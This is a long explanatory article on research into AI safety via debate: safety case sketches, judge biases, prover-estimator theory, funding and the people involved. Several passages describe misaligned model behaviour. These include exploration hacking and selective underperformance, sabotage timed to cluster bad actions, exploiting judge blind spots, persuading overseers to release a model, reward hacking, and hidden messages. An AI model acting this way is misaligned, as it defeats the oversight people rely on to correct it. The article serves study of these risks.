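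In a long comment on UK AISI's post, a critic argued that this premise hides most of the original problem. Suppose the model knows a password that people could check but would never guess. Random exploration would not find it, so a complete solution would have to make the model reveal it. The critic thought that a method that could make a model reveal anything people can verify would be nearly as hard to build as a safe model, but that partial solutions for models of limited ability were quite feasible. Irving was more hopeful. Writing the sketch had made him think that exploration hacking was a larger part of the whole problem than he had believed, which encouraged him because exploration hacking might be tractable.

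Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since tried to train debaters that persistently underperform on some topics but not others. Their results suggest that exploration hacking could be a significant problem for debate.

### Why the stakes have to be low

A model that is honest during training may change once people start using it, either because it gets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. The sketch deals with both by continuing to train the model while it is in use. The agent's answers and actions still go through debates, and the developer updates the model every few steps with the same reward. If this fails, the error rate is no longer guaranteed to stay below ε.

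Continued training protects the developer only while the judge is reliable. In the DeepMind experiment without a critic, further training made the answers worse while the reward kept rising. Continued training may also make the agent more capable, so it would need fewer bad actions to do harm.

It also corrects mistakes only after they have happened, which is why Buhl and colleagues limit the case to low-stakes settings, a term they take from Christiano. Let ρ be the most damage that any single decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most

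ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision,

ρk/√T + ρε′.

The first term is the loss due to learning, and it shrinks as decisions accumulate. With k = 10, it falls from 0.1ρ after 10,000 decisions to 0.01ρ after a million. The second term never shrinks. If ε′ is 1%, the bound allows a worst-case mistake in one decision in every hundred, indefinitely. Such a bound is tolerable if the worst mistake is a misleading paragraph that someone can correct later, but useless if a single decision could release a dangerous system.

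The fourth claim is that sabotaging a piece of research takes several bad actions, and that the agent can't take enough of them before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in nine million. But an agent that chooses when to misbehave could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. The calculation therefore requires evidence about how errors cluster as well as their average rate. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their agenda, calling a model that strategically controls its failures the worst case for safety.

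As a further check, the developer would hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. If each debate independently let through one bad paper in ten, five debates would let through one in 100,000. But a paper that exploits a blind spot of the judge would pass all five. Debates about whether a paper contains false claims may also miss a paper whose claims are true but misleading. To address this, the team proposed "unexploitable search", in which a model has to choose among acceptable answers with the right kind of randomness, so that it can't pick the one that serves some hidden aim.

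One sceptic in the comments expected the models to talk someone into letting them out, and doubted that there would be a useful period between AI capable enough to help and AI far too capable for such a setup. One author replied that this was the weakest part of the sketch, and that persuasion or tampering might prevent the developer from keeping to the rules. The team had spent less time on it because they hoped eventually to cover high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument. One idea was to have the model propose many actions and debate them before carrying any out.

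### When judges share a mistake

Debaters learn to exploit judges' consistent mistakes, while random ones cancel out over a long training run. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. People must rarely make consistent mistakes on the questions that reach them, and the model standing in for them must copy their judgements faithfully. Buhl and colleagues would check for consistent human mistakes with trial debates on questions with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may still be biased about research plans.

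Steiner asked why anyone would need debate on questions where human input is good, since people could then supervise the model directly. One author replied that people can often recognise a flaw they would not have found, and that in a debate they have to judge only one small part of the question. Debate therefore lets people give good input on more questions, but only if they judge the parts reliably.

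An experiment from October 2026 suggests that style can sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models argue about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, arguing at greater length, using professional jargon or committing logical fallacies. Sometimes they rewrote the speeches of the side accusing the real culprit, and sometimes those of the other side. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

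The tricks moved judges' verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four tricks had effects of similar size, but no single effect was statistically significant.

The paper's title overstates this result. Liu and colleagues rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never responded to the trick. An opponent who could point out that the jargon meant nothing might have removed much of the effect. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. This makes the tricks look stronger than typical ones, although a debater trained to win would also select for tricks that sway judges.

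Irving had proposed a way to limit the damage from such biases in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Earlier theory either treated people's typical answers as the truth or required the procedure M to work around their errors. He assumed instead that people are wrong about some questions and that nobody knows which. If H(x) is the human answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

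P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Here ε is the people's error rate, whereas in the safety case it was the agent's. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob gets a new power, which Irving calls Bob rejection. Bob picks a category of questions, and whenever people answer a question from that category in the debate, he may replace their answer with any answer he likes. The category can cover at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.

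If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such category. Suppose people are too optimistic about whether new safety methods work, and questions of that kind make up less than ε of the total. Bob rejects all of those questions. Alice must then support her safety method without relying on anyone's general impression of it, perhaps by asking people to judge the individual test results. If she can't, the method is not approved, even if nobody knew in advance that people were too optimistic.

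Much depends on whether μ describes the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters end up asking them, which may be very different. Suppose people get one strange kind of question wrong, it makes up one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, and a dishonest Alice learns to steer every debate towards it. If ε is 1% of normal questions, Bob can reject every question of this kind and the lie fails, but if ε is 1% of the questions in the debates, he can reject only one in a hundred of them and the lie usually succeeds. Basing μ on normal questions is therefore safer, but it also lets Bob defeat honest arguments about anything unusual. It is also harder to apply, because a developer can record what trained debaters ask but may not know the mix of questions people normally answer.

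Bob's category is too large an object to write down, since it has to say yes or no to every possible question. Irving borrowed the solution from cross-examination:

1. After seeing the question, the developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. The developer asks Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
3. Alice and Bob hold their debate.
4. Whenever the debate would put a question to people, the developer first asks a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject it. If he says yes, Bob sets the answer.

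Every copy starts from the same state, so Cliff can't adjust the category as the debate develops. But he has to work out in advance which kinds of human answer to distrust, which may be very hard. Irving did not know how to let him work this out gradually, or how much of the result would hold with realistic debaters.

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers against which to check people's judgements. Irving replied that giving a larger group of experts more time can sometimes produce better answers, which can then be used to check ordinary judgements. Otherwise he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". This method finds the largest safety margin that still lets the system do useful work, which may be smaller than the margin needed to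 allow for people's errors.

Wei Dai also suspected that the rule would block too much. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that always answers correctly whether a computer program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program, Bob can reject every answer that bears on it, because the relevant programs are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then can't win unless she can settle the question without the oracle. The same could happen with any specialised question whose evidence all belongs to one small category.

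In the comments on UK AISI's sketch, he raised a broader worry that debates would push people into questions they had never considered. He argued that people handle such questions by slow philosophical reflection, and are prone to accept bad philosophical arguments and then stick to them. Irving replied with a comparison to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but works within known limits. Similarly, debaters might be able to show that a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable, even if they can't show people the answer. Developers would then have to do without some of their systems' knowledge. Irving conceded that this approach fails if success requires the perfect answer, for example because competing AI systems would have it.

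Diverse juries are another possible defence. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that consistent errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. The argument depends on diversity. Suppose one question in ten fools every judge, and on the others each judge is right 80% of the time, independently. One judge is then right 72% of the time and a majority of three about 81%, but no jury, however large, can exceed 90%. A debater who learns to steer towards the questions that fool everyone will beat any of these juries, so adding jurors helps only if some of them don't share the bias.

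By May 2026 the UK AISI researchers had become more specific about what debate lacked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis with Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that AI safety research includes many tasks on which human judgement is consistently flawed, so an AI research agent could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. In their post on the paper, they say debate may not solve this because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

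Suppose ten experiments each produce a result that is twice as likely if a safety method works as if it doesn't. If the experiments are independent, together they turn even odds that the method works into 1,024 to 1. If they all rely on the same faulty measurement, they provide no more evidence than one experiment, and the odds are 2 to 1 at best. A judge can assess a single experiment correctly without knowing which of these cases applies.

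### The Alignment Project

UK AISI began paying outside specialists to work on such gaps through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) put the total at £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Researchers at 466 institutions sent in more than 800 applications. The fund invited 101 full proposals and accepted 60, awarding each between £50,000 and £1 million.

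Irving explained the reasoning in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and others wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He estimated that only a few thousand person-years had gone into alignment, most of them spent on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem easy, and he hoped that newcomers from other fields might find one for alignment. If the problem is fundamentally hard, he thought that would also be useful to learn, because governments could act on it. Debate, one part of this wider plan, judges a model by its outputs, and Irving wanted to combine it with methods that examine the model's internals and might catch what the judge misses.

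The alignment team's agenda listed several problems for theorists that were taken directly from the debate sketch. One was to find a general way to turn unstable arguments into stable ones, as theorists have done for some other kinds of computation. Another was to define honesty separately from correctness. A debater can be honest but mistaken, so a protocol that required only honesty might work under weaker conditions. A third was to prove that a protocol needs less stability if it only has to prevent deliberate mistakes, which the team expected to do more damage than accidental ones.

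UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists problems for cognitive scientists that return to the questions Irving and Askell asked in 2019. UK AISI wanted to know whether training works better when confident judges' verdicts are given more weight, whether judges should discuss their verdicts first, and how long they should take. It also asked for experiments in which people play the debaters. Nobody had tested prover-estimator debate with human players. The debates at New York University had not used cross-examination, the remedy from OpenAI's experiments, so it remained unclear whether it would work elsewhere.

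The 60 grants cover a much wider area than debate. Of the three projects described in UK AISI's announcement, the closest to debate is at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In its system, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This resembles a debater and a critic, but a debater is trained to win, while the checker's training aims to give it as few goals as possible. The other two projects apply economic theory to the rules around AI systems and look for more predictable training methods.

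In February 2026 UK AISI said applications for a second round of funding would open that summer. The institute now says on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It also says there that the first round awarded more than £27 million, which would account for all the money announced in February. Irving had meanwhile decided to leave the institute and start a non-profit.

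## Who works on debate now, and how much newer teams changed

Irving's new organisation, Resolution, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left AISI with Irving. Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, joined with three colleagues.

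They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley, and hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

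This grant is several times larger than the £27 million round that UK AISI's Alignment Project had split among 60 projects. But only part of the grant will pay for work on debate, and the announcement gives no breakdown by subject.

The founders could have joined an AI company, but they stayed outside because they think safety research in the companies has narrowed to a few, mostly experimental approaches, and because they may have to warn the public if they find only obstacles. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, welcomed their independence in issue 461 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*. He wrote that better alignment methods are needed before AI systems start building their successors, and that an independent group can raise the alarm about the leading companies.

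### Debate as one bet among several

The founders of Resolution know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they are funding several. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the first ones are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Personas are clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing, so a model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also start praising dictators. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason, including about themselves.

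Debate is part of scalable oversight, but it also depends on other subjects, such as learning theory. Resolution points out in its launch post that a debate game is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. Complexity theory alone can't establish whether training will reach them, as Lechner and colleagues also argue, so Resolution's founders look to theories of learning. The founders also hope to use singular learning theory to decide when to intervene in training, and scalable oversight to decide what to reward at that point.

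If Resolution tries five approaches, each with an independent 10% chance of working, there is about a 41% chance that at least one works. The chances are probably not independent, because all the teams plan to rely on the same automated research tools. If those tools produce convincing nonsense, several approaches could fail together.

### What automated proofs might add

Resolution expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments. Developers can train models to find proofs without a person judging each attempt, because a computer can check a proof, but interpreting an experiment still takes judgement. In its launch post, Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and cites AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane as a sign that models can now do serious mathematics.

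Irving imagines people choosing the definitions while models suggest conjectures, prove or refute them, and run numerical tests. In debate research, this could speed up the cycle that Barnes's team went through by hand at OpenAI. A theorist would propose a rule, models would look for a dishonest strategy that beats it, and the theorist would revise the rule. Some of this is already happening on a small scale. Lechner and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm proof ideas and examples, then wrote and checked the proofs themselves.

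A correct proof shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. A proof checker would have caught the error in the first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but the protocol's usefulness depends on how many arguments in real research are stable, which a proof checker cannot measure.

The founders have similar doubts. They expect their mathematical models to be toy versions of real training, so even a formal proof would need experimental tests. They are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone, because spotting some mistakes takes good research judgement. They also admit that they may hire experienced researchers whom other new groups need, while offering few places to people who still need training.

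### The other groups

In 2026, Google DeepMind published the largest experiment in debate training so far. The paper, by Kenton and colleagues, has eleven authors, one of whom has since left the company. The team used private data and a private training algorithm, so outside researchers can't repeat the work exactly. To keep the two roles stable, they cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so training took more compute. They plan to move on to tasks that have no checkable answers, and to test whether debate makes models less deceptive or flattering.

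UK AISI has lost the people who led its work on debate. Irving still advises the institute, and in *Reflections on AISI* he invites experienced researchers to apply for his old job. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, so replacing those leaders may take a while. Until then, the institute's main contribution to debate will probably be the grants it has already made, few of which concern debate directly.

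OpenAI and Anthropic have published little on debate lately. OpenAI's closest work since it announced the idea in 2018 is on critics that help people check answers. The latest debate report under Anthropic's own name appears to be Radhakrishnan's 2023 update, though some Anthropic researchers worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments in 2024. Both companies gave money to the Alignment Project. They may also use related methods without publishing them. Irving believes every leading company plans to have models help supervise other models.

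Several small teams now run experiments that need no access to a company's private models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has three authors, two of them from Palaestra Research. One of those two, Elasky, has support from Coefficient Giving and was a highly ranked competitive debater at school. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post on the same work, the team describes how hard it was to find suitable questions. It abandoned three standard question sets because too many of the listed answers were wrong, and several others because the models already solved almost all the questions.

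A commenter on that post objected that Palaestra's method was not really debate, since the critic may agree with the proposer, and called it "a scaffolded grader". Palaestra accepted that its form of debate is not adversarial. It wants to test competitive versions in training, but this may be expensive. The objection also applies to some other recent work. Good results with cooperative critics would show that they are a useful way to check answers, but not that a judge can cope with two debaters who will say anything to win.

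Arcadia Alignment wants to connect the theory to the tasks that safety researchers care about. Its scalable oversight team's first publication was the study of choosing among ready-made critiques instead of training a critic. Pfau co-wrote it and also worked on another small team's training experiment that year.

The group around the University of Buenos Aires, Carro and sixteen colleagues, is larger. Eight of the seventeen are at that university, and the others are elsewhere in Argentina and in Italy, Spain and France. They collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from AI judges. Experiments with human judges have been rare since OpenAI's ended, and theirs are among the few that use current models as debaters.

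The theorists mostly work at universities. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin, and Lijie Chen is at Berkeley. Lechner's co-authors work at Canadian institutions and a small laboratory called CORAL. Canadian public bodies and companies that sponsor the Vector Institute in Toronto paid for part of their work. Vinayak Pathak, one of the four, has funding from Coefficient Giving and from ARIA, a British research agency separate from UK AISI.

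Coefficient Giving therefore supports Resolution, as well as a member of Palaestra and one of the Canadian paper's authors. If Coefficient Giving's priorities changed, several of the newer efforts could shrink at once. Resolution hopes for more donors, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the money that Anthropic's stock market listing may release as possible sources. This would reduce its dependence on a single funder, but more of its funding would then come from wealth created by companies it may need to criticise.

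### Who wrote the papers

"AI safety via debate" (2018) had three authors, and only one of them, Irving, is an author of any of the main papers on debate published since 2022. The table covers sixteen of these papers.

| Year | Work | Kind | 2018 author | Others who had worked on debate papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues (two papers) | Experiment | None | None |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Experiment | None | Bowman |
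| 2023 | Doubly-efficient debate | Theory | Irving | None |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Experiment | None | Bowman, Perez, Radhakrishnan |
| 2024 | Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Experiment | None | Brown-Cohen |
| 2024 | *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Experiment | None | Michael, Rein |
| 2025 | UK AISI's safety case sketch | Research plan | Irving | None |
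| 2025 | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Theory | Irving | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras |
| 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Theory | Irving | Brown-Cohen |
| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Experiment | None | None |
| 2026 | Arcadia Alignment | Experiment | None | Pfau |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | Experiment | None | Kenton, Siegel, Brown-Cohen |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues | Theory | None | All four |
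| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Experiment | None | Carro |
| 2026 | Lechner and colleagues | Theory | None | None |

None of the ten experimental papers shares an author with the 2018 paper, "AI safety via debate". Newcomers revived the experiments, starting with Bowman's group at New York University. Bowman acknowledged that they did not invent the idea.

Irving co-wrote three of the five theoretical papers and the safety case sketch. The other two papers respond to this work. Li and colleagues simplify the prover-estimator protocol, while Holland and colleagues look for hidden messages in doubly-efficient debate. Without Irving, the experiments would probably have been much the same, but perhaps nobody would have seriously tried to solve the problem that had stopped the work at OpenAI.

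Irving also brought in money and people. He helped direct government funds to outside specialists, then co-founded an organisation with a much larger budget. An authorship table doesn't show this, and it makes some newer teams look more independent than they are. For example, Pfau advised Arcadia while working with Irving.

Jonah Brown-Cohen appears most often in the table, with six papers to Irving's four, and worked on both the theory and DeepMind's experiments. Bowman has four papers, all experimental. Much of the continuity since 2022 came from people like them, who joined after the original group and before the teams of 2026.

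### What set the revival off

Better language models explain much of the growth in debate research, but the growth began before models could debate well. The New York group's experiments began in 2022 with human writers, and GPT-4 was a poor debater when Michael and colleagues tried it in 2023. Models became good enough for useful experiments around the time of Khan and colleagues' 2024 paper. After that, researchers could run thousands of debates without recruiting anyone, and small teams could join in.

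The New York group may have started when it did simply because several of its members had just built QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories. It gave them hard questions with known answers and a text they could hide from the judge, which solved part of the problem that Irving and Askell had described in 2019. This is an inference from the overlapping author lists.

New theory came too late to restart the experiments, and few experimenters have used it. Most have tested simple exchanges of an answer and an objection, and Elasky and colleagues say their method differs from the theoretical protocols. The theory mattered more at UK AISI, whose safety case needed an answer to obfuscated arguments. It also gave outside theorists precise problems to work on, and most of their papers appeared in 2026.

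The large sums came later still. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its grants in February 2026, after most of the experiments on judges had appeared. Smaller grants may have helped earlier. So far, funding explains why the present effort is as large as it is better than it explains why the effort began. Resolution's grant is too recent to have produced many results.

Reward hacking best explains why DeepMind trained models on debate in 2026. In its earlier paper, DeepMind studied whether debate helps a weak judge, but in the new one it presents debate as a way to fix a flaw in a training method that developers already use. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to become a dominant source of rewards for tasks without checkable answers, which gives a company a practical reason to pay for the work. Irving told 80,000 Hours that companies have tried hard to get rid of reward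 hacking, but it still appears in models they release.

*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) had already described a practical need of this kind, for feedback on long policy or science reports that the reader can't check. No model could write such a report in 2018, but models could attempt one by the time of the talk, so the problem debate was meant to solve had become much less hypothetical.

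### Whether the work is worth doing

Some people who worry about AI think research on debate does more harm than good. One of them argued this at length with Rohin Shah in the comments under a 2024 post by DeepMind's safety team. The critic was concerned about risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. Debate might fix the visible faults in AI systems but leave deeper ones, and careful, well-informed engineers could then trust a system they should not have built.

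Suppose, using invented figures, that each release of a powerful system carries a 10% risk of disaster and debate reduces this to 8%. If developers think the risk has fallen to 2% and release two systems instead of one, the total risk rises from 10% to about 15%, even though each system is safer.

Shah replied that the argument proves too much, because safety researchers in most fields have paid little attention to risk compensation and have still reduced total risk, as with seat belts in cars. The critic agreed about other fields but thought AI was different, because developers can build systems without understanding them and may not survive a serious mistake. Their sense of the danger could therefore fall much further than the actual danger.

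Much of the dispute was about what would happen without such research. The critic thought the research weakened the case for stronger measures, such as international limits on AI development. Shah thought that if all work on building safe AI stopped, companies would hardly slow down. He put the chance of a complete ban on advanced AI research below 5%, and probably below 1%. He accepted that work on debate looks harmful if disaster is nearly certain without international coordination, whatever technical researchers do, but he didn't believe that premise, and the discussion ended there.

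The critic would have supported most technical approaches if there were 25 years to get things right. Even on a shorter schedule, the critic thought it useful to learn how debate fails, but much less useful to raise benchmark scores. By this standard, the obfuscated arguments finding was one of the field's best results. DeepMind's 2026 paper partly meets the standard too, since it reports both gains in accuracy and how critics in its experiments fooled the judge.

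Irving agrees with parts of both positions. He told 80,000 Hours that AI development should already have slowed down, but he works on making stronger systems safe. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles as readily as successes, because a convincing argument that alignment is hard could help persuade governments or companies to wait. This would answer the critic only if decision-makers paid as much attention to obstacles as to successes, and nobody has measured how either affects their decisions.
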